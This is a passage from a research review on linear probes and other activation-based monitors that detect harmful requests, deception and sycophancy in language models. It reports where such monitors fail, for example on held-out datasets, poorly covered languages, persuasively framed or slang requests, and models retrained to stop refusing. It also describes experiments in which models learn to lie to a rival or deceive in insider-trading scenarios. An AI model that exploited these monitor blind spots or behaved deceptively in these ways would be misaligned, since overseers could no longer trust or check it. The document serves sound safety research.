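Another approach is to put the same cues in both classes. XSTest contrasts its harmless requests with harmful ones, such as how to kill a person, that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used this set to train linear probes on four models, each time holding out one type of harmless request and its harmful counterparts for testing. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so they were evidently using more than vocabulary.

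Much of that advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, a set of prompts by other writers. The probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84 there, against 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, they caught 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts and flagged no more than 3% of ordinary instructions, but they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. With a different threshold, chosen to catch 90% of XSTest's harmful requests, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench.

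A probe can also respond to the source of a text. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on an early layer separated two harmless collections from each other better (an AUROC of 0.866) than it separated harmful requests from harmless ones (0.643). On a middle layer, the AUROC was 0.792 between the harmless collections and 0.933 between harmful and harmless requests. A threshold that blocked 1% of one harmless collection blocked 26% of the harmless requests in another. Developers can easily compare harmless collections in this way because the comparison needs no harmful examples.

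### Benchmarks and attacks left out of training

A monitor's builders cannot collect examples of every future harm, but they can estimate how a probe will handle unforeseen data by leaving a whole dataset out of training and testing on it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this with 18 datasets of harmful requests, attacks and harmless text. For a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when every dataset appeared in training and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out. On three other models, the AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

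Fomin also trained a classifier that identified which dataset a text came from, using the activations, with 89% accuracy. Most of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless text, so recognising the source was often enough to know the label. Removing the directions that identified the datasets made the probe slightly worse on new datasets, apparently because those directions also carried information about harm.

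*Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets and several probe designs. The best design averaged 0.918 on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar ones. A probe with a hidden layer averaged 0.844 within each dataset but 0.747 when scores from all the datasets were combined. Its scores were not comparable across datasets, which matters for a monitor that must use one threshold for all traffic.

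Fomin then left whole categories out of the training data. These included jailbreaks, which use role play and other tricks to get around a model's safety training, and indirect injections, which hide instructions in emails or other material the model processes. The table shows the Llama probe's accuracy, which for malicious inputs is roughly the share it detected.

| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
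|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless text | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The probe's performance fell most on direct harmful requests. That category consists of AdvBench and HarmBench, whose activations resemble each other, so training on one helps the probe detect the other. Performance fell only slightly on jailbreaks and injections, possibly because the datasets within those categories have so little in common that training on one hardly helps the probe detect another. The small losses could also mean that the probe had learned something common to many attacks, but the variation within categories supports the first explanation. With one dataset left out of training at a time, the probe caught 99% of one set of injections and was only 63% accurate on another.

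Some of the misses occurred even though the backbone contained relevant information. Reading the last token before the model's reply instead of the last token of the user's message raised the catch rate on HarmBench from 43% to 65%. When Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge the inputs, it caught 86% of the direct harmful requests, while the probe caught 70%. For indirect injections, the model caught 7% and the probe caught 67%. A poor result from one method is therefore weak evidence that the backbone lacks information another method could use.

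*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) held out each of seven safety benchmarks in turn and averaged the results over nine models. It compared an ordinary linear probe on the best layer with a simpler method, which measures how far an input's activation lies along the line between the average harmless and average harmful activations at each layer and then combines these measurements.

| Benchmark left out | AUROC of best single-layer probe | AUROC of averages across layers |
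|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.751 | 0.877 |
| BeaverTails | 0.754 | 0.733 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.832 | 0.937 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.835 | 0.920 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.870 | 0.906 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.880 | 0.868 |
| XSTest | 0.975 | 0.979 |
| Mean | 0.842 | 0.889 |

On familiar benchmarks, the single-layer probe had scored higher, 0.941 against 0.911. Sim and Park suggest that fitting a boundary closely to the training mixture makes it sharper on that mixture but less sharp on other data. They measured the gap between the two classes relative to the spread within each class. This gap shrank from 2.80 in training to 0.85 on three hard benchmarks (ToxicChat, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF) for fitted boundaries, but only from 1.06 to 0.95 for differences between averages.

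The high score on XSTest is surprising because alarming words badly misled Wang and colleagues' probes. Training on six varied benchmarks seems to have taught Sim and Park's probes to rank requests with alarming words well. On the three hard benchmarks, however, the best of their variants caught only 37.5% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%.

These experiments exclude certain sources and styles of attack from the training data, not subjects such as fraud or self-harm. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) divides harm by subject into 55 subcategories and reports high accuracy for a separate probe on each. But each probe was trained on ten examples of its own subcategory and ten ordinary instructions from Alpaca, so detecting the topic would have been enough to tell them apart. To find out whether a probe can detect fraud without labels for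 fraud, researchers would need to train it on other harms and test it on fraudulent and legitimate requests about money. Even then, success would not show whether the model has one general concept of harm or several harms share the same features.

### Languages the model knows poorly

Translating a request changes its words but should preserve the harm. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text online, but only 43.9% in six languages with little, such as Swahili, Amharic and Khmer. Yet a direction computed from the ten languages with the most text online separated harmful from harmless requests in the others, usually with an AUROC above 0.85.

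Harmful requests in the poorly covered languages did score lower, so a threshold set on English or French could miss them. One or two labelled examples of each class in the new language were often enough to choose a better one. Aziz and colleagues concluded that the models often represent the harm but fail to act on it. (Recognising harm and refusing a request are separate matters, even in English.)

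Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, objected that the harmless requests in that study were too easy. They trained probes in English and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. When the harmless examples were ordinary instructions, the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B was at least 0.977 in every language. When they came from XSTest, the AUROC was 0.993 in French and 0.931 in Hindi, but 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. Aya Expanse showed the same pattern.

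Bad translation does not seem to explain all of this. The Telugu and Vietnamese translations were about equally good when translated back into English and compared with the original, yet switching to XSTest lowered performance by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. Tokenization may contribute, since the model used about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word. But it used more than five in Hindi, about as many as in Amharic, and performance fell far less in Hindi. Nine languages are too few to separate the possible causes.

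The test's successes are also hard to interpret because the probe had trained on the English versions of the same 450 requests. With 3,584 activations per request, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels for that many requests, as Cover's theorem implies. The high score in French might therefore show only that a French sentence produces activations similar to those of its English original. A test of whether the probe detects harm should use translations of requests that were not in its training data.

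For the same reason, the failure in Amharic shows only that the English boundary does not work there, not that the model has no concept of harm in that language. The model may not understand the requests, the translation may have lost the difference between harmful and harmless ones, or that difference may lie along another direction. A probe trained on many Amharic requests, with alarming words in both classes, could test the last possibility. If it succeeded on new requests, the information was present and the English probe had missed it. Failure would make poor understanding of Amharic a more likely explanation, though the probe might still be too weak.

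### Detecting harm without harm labels

Anomaly detectors avoid the need to list harms in advance. They learn what harmless activations normally look like and flag whatever differs. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) presents a simple one, built from 200 harmless prompts. It finds the direction along which their activations vary most and measures each prompt's angle θ from that direction. If the harmless prompts have a mean angle μ and a standard deviation σ, the anomaly score of a new prompt is

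a(θ) = (θ − μ)²/(2σ²) + constant

so an unusually large angle and an unusually small one both count as suspicious. On six model variants, the detector separated harmful from normal prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.937, and it separated harmful prompts from XSTest's harmless ones perfectly.

These results warrant caution. The angles of the harmful prompts varied only about a ninth as much as those of the normal ones, which might be due to harm or to a shared writing style. Harmful prompts also had larger angles than normal prompts in one model and smaller angles in another, so a larger angle does not consistently indicate harm. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), which covers 12 models, methods that did not use harm labels did worse at every layer than probes trained with them.

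*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) describes a detector that uses the components of a sparse autoencoder. Similar inputs tend to activate the same few components, so the detector can judge a new input using only 1% to 2% of the components, which makes it easier to learn what is normal from limited data. Its performance was close to the best possible when the researchers allowed 1% of the calibration data to come from outside the normal set. A few abnormal examples therefore still seem valuable, even for a method designed to work without them.

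An anomaly detector trained only on harmless examples cannot learn which differences indicate harm. It may flag a harmless request because the language or file format is new, and miss a fraudulent invoice that looks just like the thousands of real ones in its training data. It could miss the invoice even if the backbone represented the fraud clearly, because the fraud feature would be one small difference among many ordinary ones.

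## Models that never learned a concept or had it removed

Knowing how to cause a harm is different from recognising that a text concerns it. The request "help me hide income from the tax office" is plainly about tax evasion, but it may take an accountant to see that a chain of loans between three companies has no other purpose. If developers keep a subject out of a model's training data, the model lacks the accountant's kind of knowledge, but a probe on its activations might still detect the open request, and perhaps the disguised one too. The most direct way to test this is to use models with known gaps in their training.

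### Keeping a subject out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without text related to biological threats. They wanted a safeguard that would keep working after a model's release, when anyone can download and retrain it. They used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject. They then removed the 8.42% of documents in the main training data that contained at least two of these terms.

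They compared two filters on the last 50 billion tokens. One applied the same rule and removed 9.36% of the documents. The other used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones, so it removed 4.96%.

To measure the lost knowledge, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than guessing on another version, in which they never saw the options side by side, while their general knowledge barely changed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subject, over ten times as many as earlier methods.

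The filtered models lacked facts about the subject but could still follow text about it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the models answered questions about it well. A probe would therefore have activations from a model that can follow the text. However, a model can find an answer in a passage without recognising that the passage is dangerous, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test for that recognition.

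Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) and a separate team led by Maini found that models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour after safety training. Both teams suggested that a model must understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this applies to tendencies, such as producing insults or going along with harmful requests, but not to precise knowledge. A scientific fact appears in only a few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. But a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude, and it can learn what it does need from almost any text.

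They present this as speculation, and it concerns a model's behaviour, not what a probe can detect. But a similar division may apply to monitors. A probe might assemble a concept such as toxicity from features the model learned elsewhere, as with the lottery adverts, but it could not supply a missing technical fact unless it learned that fact from its labels.

### Recognising the removed subject

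Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested recognition directly. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents, since a document about farming may contain one sentence about a disease. Neither of their two methods trained the model to predict the medical tokens. One left those tokens in the model's input, and the other replaced them with a placeholder.

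The placeholder method removed the most knowledge. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. When a user asked how to tell a cold from Covid, a model trained with placeholders described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C, evidently because it had learned the word "cold" from other subjects.

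A probe could still recognise medical text. Rathi and Radford trained the same kind of linear probe on filtered and unfiltered models to separate medical from non-medical tokens. The probes on the filtered models were only slightly worse, and the difference was smaller in larger models.

The researchers also trained the largest models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions. The model trained with placeholders refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

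Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered models separate tokens they have trained on from tokens they have not. On this account, a medical term stands out because it is unfamiliar, and the model needs no concept of medicine. To test this, they trained probes to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. On small models, the probes could tell either branch of medicine from non-medical text about equally well with or without filtering. But they were much worse at telling the two branches apart when the model had been trained with filtering.

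The probes for medical text were also trained on about two million labelled tokens, so they could have memorised much of the medical vocabulary. A baseline using probes on an untrained model would therefore be useful. The result still shows that a probe can recognise a subject well from the activations of a model with almost no usable knowledge of it.

Unfamiliarity would be a crude signal for a safety monitor. A probe that relied on it might flag a sailing manual or a rare dialect as readily as a weapons question. It would also have trouble separating the dangerous part of a removed subject from the harmless part, since both would be unfamiliar to the model. This matters for filters like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed a good deal of ordinary biology along with the dangerous material.

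### The same harm probe on twin models

The cleanest test would be to train the same probe on two models that differ only in whether their training data included a certain harm. Li and colleagues came close to this with toxicity. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They trained a linear probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads to predict whether people had rated a text as toxic.

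The probes were slightly more accurate on the model with 25% forum posts. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points. That average includes many heads that contribute little, and the forum posts increased the number of heads with highly accurate probes. In a separate check, the researchers trained probes on another set of comments and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's best probe direction. About 6 were toxic for the model without forum posts and 11 for the model with them.

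So most of what these probes needed was available without the forum. Web text that passes a toxicity filter still contains anger, prejudice and the names of groups that people insult, and probably some toxic text that the filter missed. The toxicity result therefore concerns a concept that was rare in training but not wholly absent, and many of its components were common.

Li and colleagues used a toy model to study how rarity affects a concept. They trained small transformers on 12 artificial features that had to share four dimensions, and measured each feature's entanglement as

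E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

where v_i is the direction of feature i, with length 1. This is the feature's largest overlap with any other. With 12 features in four dimensions, the average cannot fall below √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)) = 0.43, and in practice it was about 0.8. Features with little training data had greater overlap, which dropped sharply as the researchers added data. Filtering may therefore leave a concept in the activations but make it harder to separate from others.

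The difference also affected how well steering worked. Without steering, a model trained on data with 10% forum posts produced more toxic text than one trained without them (a score of 49.5 against 41.4, where 100 is the most toxic). Weak steering away from toxicity lowered the first model's score to 16.3 and the second's to 36.3.

No published study appears to have repeated this twin comparison with a dangerous technical subject. O'Brien and colleagues list how ignorance works inside a model as a question for future work, and they have released their filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers could make the comparison now. They would need harmful and harmless requests from the same branch of science, including some whose purpose is obvious and some whose purpose only an expert would recognise.

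If the probe did equally well on the filtered and unfiltered models, the removed documents would not be necessary for recognising those requests. The probe might be using general signs of bad intent, or a combination of simpler features learned from its labels. This would be encouraging for developers who want both filtering and monitoring, but it would not show that the unfiltered model lacked a more specific concept, because the probe might work without using one.

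If the probe did much worse on the filtered twin, the removed text must have taught the unfiltered model something that the probe relied on and could not replace from its labels. This might happen mainly with the disguised requests, like the chain of loans. Developers should first try retraining the probe with more labels, since the filtered model may contain the same information in a form that takes longer to learn. If that failed, the filtered model would need a separate monitor built on a model that had kept the knowledge.

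If the probe failed on both twins, researchers could conclude little about filtering, because the models might be too small, the probe too weak, or the relevant facts missing from the requests. The probe could also score better on the filtered twin if unfamiliar tokens make the subject stand out. Researchers could check for that by adding harmless texts about other subjects that neither model had seen.

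### A genome model and 37 examples

The most striking claim that knowledge survived filtering comes from a probe on Evo 2, a model that predicts genetic sequences much as a language model predicts text. Its developers left a large class of viruses, including those that infect people, out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether a linear probe on the model's activations could still predict virulence, a measure of how deadly a virus is. They trained the probe on 37 examples and tested it on another 332, all from one type of virus.

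At Evo 2's best layer, the correlation between predicted and measured virulence was 0.46, so the predictions accounted for about a fifth of the variation in measured virulence (0.46² ≈ 0.21). As a control, the researchers trained the same probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model with the same number of layers and activations. Evo 2's correlation was 77% higher than Llama's, which puts Llama's at about 0.26.

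Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge during training despite the filter. The size of the probe's training set seems to support this conclusion, since a probe cannot learn much about virulence from 37 labels.

But the result has another explanation. Evo 2 learned from other organisms how genetic sequences vary, and these general features may place similar viruses close together in its activations. If similar viruses also tend to be similarly virulent, a probe can make rough predictions by comparison with known cases. Because the probe has far more weights than examples, the usual least-squares solution picks the smallest weights that fit, and then predicts

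ŷ(h) = α₁(h)·y₁ + α₂(h)·y₂ + … + α₃₇(h)·y₃₇

Here y₁ to y₃₇ are the known virulence values, and each α depends only on how the new activations h compare with the 37 training ones. The prediction therefore combines a comparison from the backbone with virulence information from the labels. Success with a few labels shows that the comparison is useful, but Evo 2 may have learned it without learning anything specific to virulence.

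Lu and colleagues raised a related objection in 2025, arguing that differences between parts of the genome can inflate a model's score when it sorts human mutations into two classes. Wei and colleagues reply that this does not directly apply to their work, because they predict a continuous quantity from whole viral genomes. They add that generalising from underlying features to new cases is what makes such a model risky.

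Their second point is persuasive about misuse, because someone who wants a prediction does not care whether Evo 2 had the concept or the probe learned it. But it does not show what Evo 2 learned. The first point doesn't either, because a random split can put close relatives in both the training and test sets, whether or not the label is continuous. Holding out whole groups of related viruses would be a harder test. Comparing the sequences directly, without a neural network, would show how much Evo 2 adds.

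No version of Evo 2 was trained on the excluded viruses from the start, but Wei and colleagues trained the model further on about 94,000 sequences of the virus in question. This improved the best correlation by only 5%. The relevant knowledge may already have been in the model, or the probe may have relied on general features that the extra training hardly changed. Wei and colleagues caution that the overall predictive power is modest, that they tested only one type of virus, and that the results do not show a real-world threat.

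### What a probe recovers after unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model, which takes less compute than retraining from scratch on filtered data. Researchers who study unlearning in image networks often have a comparison model that never saw the unwanted data, because they usually judge success against a network retrained from scratch without it.

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made networks forget one of ten image categories. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on its last-layer activations, using labelled images from all ten categories. The table shows how often the network and the probe each recognised images from the forgotten category.

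| Network | Network's own accuracy | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Further training with random labels for the category | 0% | 92.5% |
| SCRUB, which trains the network to differ from the original on the category | 0% | 74.8% |
| NegGrad+, which reverses the usual training on the category | 0% | 67.1% |
| Retrained without the category | 0% | 77.4% |

Gao and colleagues traced the difference to the network's final step, which compares the activations with a list of weights for each category. Unlearning had mostly turned the forgotten category's weights away from its activations, which still formed a distinct cluster. Changing only those final weights usually reduced the network's own accuracy to zero or nearly zero.

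The last row matters most for interpreting a probe's success, because the retrained network had never seen the category. A probe still recognised it 77.4% of the time, against 10% for guessing. In a test with 100 categories, a probe recognised one unseen category 85.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% for a probe on the original network. Gao and colleagues attribute this to features that transfer between categories. A network that has learned features such as wings, metal and sky from images of birds, cars and ships has much of what a probe needs to identify aeroplanes.

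A high probe score after unlearning therefore does not by itself show that knowledge remains. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) recommends comparing it with the score on a retrained network and counting only the excess as retained knowledge. By that standard, the network with random labels retained some knowledge, because its probe scored 15 points higher than the retrained network's. SCRUB and NegGrad+ left no excess, although a probe could still recognise the category most of the time.

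The baseline varies between experiments. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) used the same kind of network and the same image collection, but its probe recognised the forgotten category only 45.1% of the time on the retrained network, compared with 98.2% on the original. The probe was trained for only ten passes at a low learning rate, which may explain some of the difference.

Language models give stronger evidence of leftover knowledge, because the missing item can be a specific fact instead of a category. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes tests on three unlearning benchmarks. For each layer of an unlearned model, the researchers trained a decoder to produce answers from the activations, starting from the model's own output parameters, and tested it on held-out questions. They found that unlearning mostly leaves the information in the model but stops the output stage from responding to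 it. A model could fail every multiple-choice question while the decoder still recovered the answers as free text.

General features cannot easily explain this. Shapes learned from birds may help a probe recognise aeroplanes, but not where a particular person was born. If the held-back answers do not follow from the training answers, the decoder must get them from the model. Activations that still contain such facts are a risk if someone can retrain the model, but they may help a monitor. A model that refuses or fails to answer dangerous questions after unlearning may still compute enough for a probe to recognise those questions.

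### Statements about which the model knows nothing

A linear probe gives every text a score, even when the model has no information about the subject. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) concluded from visualisations, probes and interventions that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of simple statements along a line. A truth probe that divides this line into "true" and "false" has no category for statements whose truth the model does not represent, so it labels them true or false anyway.

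Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose a third class. Let K be what a model learned in training, φ a statement and ¬φ its negation. With thresholds ζ and ξ, they define

- **true:** P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- **false:** P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ
- **neither:** P(φ | K) < ζ and P(¬φ | K) < ξ

For example, if both thresholds are 0.8 and a model gives a statement and its negation 0.5 each, the statement is neither true nor false for that model.

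The researchers could not inspect the training data of the 16 models they tested, so they wrote statements about invented things that no model could have seen in training, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They combined these with true and false statements about real cities, medicines and words. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified the statements about invented things as true or false, even with an added calibration step that let the probes output "neither" when the score did not clearly favour one class.

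Probes trained with all three classes did much better. The best one also used every token instead of only the last, and transferred best to subjects outside its training data. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a low score for truth did not necessarily mean a high score for falsehood.

The third class may detect strange names rather than ignorance. "Staakess" is an unusual string of letters, and a probe could learn to recognise such strings, much as the probes for medical text may have recognised untrained tokens. A better test would use two familiar names whose connection the model never learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need checking against more natural examples, such as events that happened after a model's training ended.

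They also point out a problem with the labels. The statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau has no basis for judging it. If researchers label the statement false and train a probe on it, the probe has to find some other cue that predicts the label. The same can happen when developers train a harm probe on disguised requests that the backbone cannot understand, or on requests in a language it barely knows. Although the labels are correct, training on them teaches the probe to rely on wording, topic or unfamiliar names. If a subject was missing from the backbone's training, a low harm score may mean only that the probe found none of its usual cues, so developers should not treat it as evidence that a request is safe.

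## Entangled concepts: when the probe reads something close to the harm

Even when a model represents a harm clearly, a probe on it can give misleading scores, because the probe may have learned to detect something that usually accompanies the harm. Models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so a probe trained to detect harm may detect a coming refusal instead. In most experiments on lying, the model lies because someone told it to, so a probe trained to detect lies may detect the instruction instead. Ordinary test data will not reveal the error, because it contains the same correlations.

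### Two labels that agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* isolates the problem in a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. If researchers train a "truth probe" only on conversations with allies, its labels fit both the secret bit and the answer the game calls for, because the two are always the same in those conversations.

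| Listener | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for | Score of a probe that reads the bit | Score of a probe that reads the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both probes detect the truth with an AUROC of 1.0 in conversations with allies, but with rivals one still has an AUROC of 1.0 and the other has 0. The two sets of training labels are identical, so training on either gives the same weights, and we can't tell from more conversations with allies which concept the probe detects. The probe may also detect a blend of the two, with most of the weight on whichever feature differs more between the classes, as with the probe that detected questions.

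In one experiment, Gemma-2-9B learned from rewards to lie to the rival every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, but a probe trained on both kinds reached 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't establish that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, however, and may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified new ally conversations perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

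In this game the two concepts coincided in the labels, but the activations represented them separately, so better training data solved the problem. If a backbone used a single direction for both, a linear probe could not separate them, whatever labels it was trained on.

### Harmfulness and refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. Activations at the end of the request clustered by harmfulness, while those at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, so an accepted harmful request lay among accepted harmless ones.

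Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make the model refuse a harmless request. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Without steering, the model answered "No" for harmless requests. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it unchanged.

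The switch to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because a refusal might also begin with "No". Zhao and colleagues think the refusal direction may just produce refusal words, in which case it could have led to "No" whatever the model's judgement was.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a similar separation in OLMo-3. Deleting the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero but hardly changed the model's moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the activations between matched requests and found that about three-quarters of what drives refusal lies outside the directions for moral content. This causal test covered one model, and Llama's refusals seemed to depend more broadly on moral content.

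A probe that reads refusal gives a low score to harmful requests that the model would answer, and those are the ones an operator needs a monitor to catch. Zhao and colleagues therefore built Latent Guard, which compares the activations at the end of a request with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. On harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, they reported 75% accuracy with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta.

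Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested Latent Guard on 15 models. Its training set consists of harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so harm and refusal coincide perfectly in the labels. To find out which of them the scores follow, the researchers used requests on which models disagree. For models A and B, they took the requests that exactly one of them refused and computed

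Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Here π_AB is the AUROC of A's score for predicting A's refusals, and π_BA is the same for B. If the scores depended only on the request, both models' scores would rank the requests identically. Since A refuses exactly what B answers, the two AUROCs would add up to 1, and Π would be zero. If each score followed its own model's decision, Π would be positive.

The median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.45 for the probability that the model's reply begins with a refusal word. The same 200 training examples therefore produced a probe for something close to harm at the end of the request and a probe for refusal at the end of the prompt.

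But the harm signal was fragile. Mishra and colleagues collected 2,248 requests with misleading wording, such as harmful requests written in slang or with a persuasive justification, and harmless ones that used violent words. They set each reader's threshold so that it flagged harmless requests at the same rate as the model refused them, typically about 4.5%.

| Reader | Harmful requests caught (median) |
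|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard at the end of the request | 23% |
| Latent Guard at the end of the prompt | 44% |
| Linear probe at the end of the request, 2,000 examples per class | 31% |
| Classifier on general-purpose text embeddings, same examples | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |

The 44% is weaker evidence for the refusal signal than it appears, because Latent Guard caught 94% of the harmful requests that the model refused and only 18% of those it answered. Some of the requests counted as answered had also been refused, because the researchers identified refusals by a list of phrases. In an audit of 135 harmful requests counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in other words. Much of the gain therefore came from detecting full or partial refusals that the phrase list had missed.

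The scores at the end of the request were largely independent of refusal but seldom better than a text classifier's. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.81, against 0.79 for the embedding classifier. The probe's one clear advantage was on requests with persuasive framing, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher and it led in all 15 models. Latent Guard itself did worse than a word-count classifier and Llama Guard 3 in every model, although Zhao and colleagues had reported a more favourable comparison.

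### A retrained model whose harm direction stayed intact

If models represent harm and refusal separately, retraining might change one without changing the other. Zhao and colleagues found that training models to accept harmful requests hardly changed the harmfulness signal. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, found a similar case in DarkIdol, a publicly available version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that its maker retrained to stop refusing.

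Messenger measured the separation between harmful and harmless requests, meaning the gap between the two classes relative to the spread within each. The separation was 5.67 in the original Llama and 5.45 in DarkIdol, and the direction was largely unchanged. In DarkIdol, the separation was at least 4.0 in every layer between 20% and 90% of the way through the model. Yet on 20 harmful requests, the original complied 57% of the time and DarkIdol complied 97% of the time. In another modified Llama, whose maker had removed the refusal direction from the weights, the separation fell to 3.33.

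The measurement used only 16 pairs of requests, such as one about building an explosive device paired with one about building a birdhouse. The 95% confidence interval for DarkIdol runs from 2.4 to 6.1, so the measurement could have missed a moderate loss. Messenger did not establish how DarkIdol's training produced the change.

The result is encouraging for anyone who monitors users, because a harm probe would probably still work on a model that has lost its refusals. But it also means that someone checking whether a downloaded model is safe can't conclude from an intact harm direction that the model will refuse.

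### Deception, instructions and role-play

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect an intention to deceive. A system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to be either honest or deceptive. They then put the start of the same true statement into both replies, stopping where it could still end truthfully or falsely, and trained the probes on those shared words. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), these probes reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading, but Parrack and colleagues later found that they often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive.

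The pairs rule out topic as an explanation because every fact appears in both classes, but they do not separate deceiving from being instructed to deceive. In a control experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, none of the replies stated a value, so none was a lie, but probes could still distinguish the two instructions.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) repeated the design on Llama-3.1-8B with five probes. Four of the probes scored above 0.95 on an unfamiliar test where honest and deceptive examples differed only in the system prompt. On a second unfamiliar test, where the system prompt was the same and only the answer differed, the best score was 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that the model was too small, since the original probe had reached 0.964 on the second test with the 70B model. But probes that had learned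 to recognise deceptive instructions would produce the same pattern.

Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim. In 29% of the non-sycophantic training examples, the model agreed with a true claim. A probe that detected only agreement would score sycophantic examples the same as these and higher than the other 71%, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. The best sycophancy probe reached 0.976 on familiar subjects, so it had learned more than agreement. On arithmetic it reached only 0.879, which is barely better than detecting agreement if the arithmetic examples had the same mixture. They acknowledge that they did not test for this.

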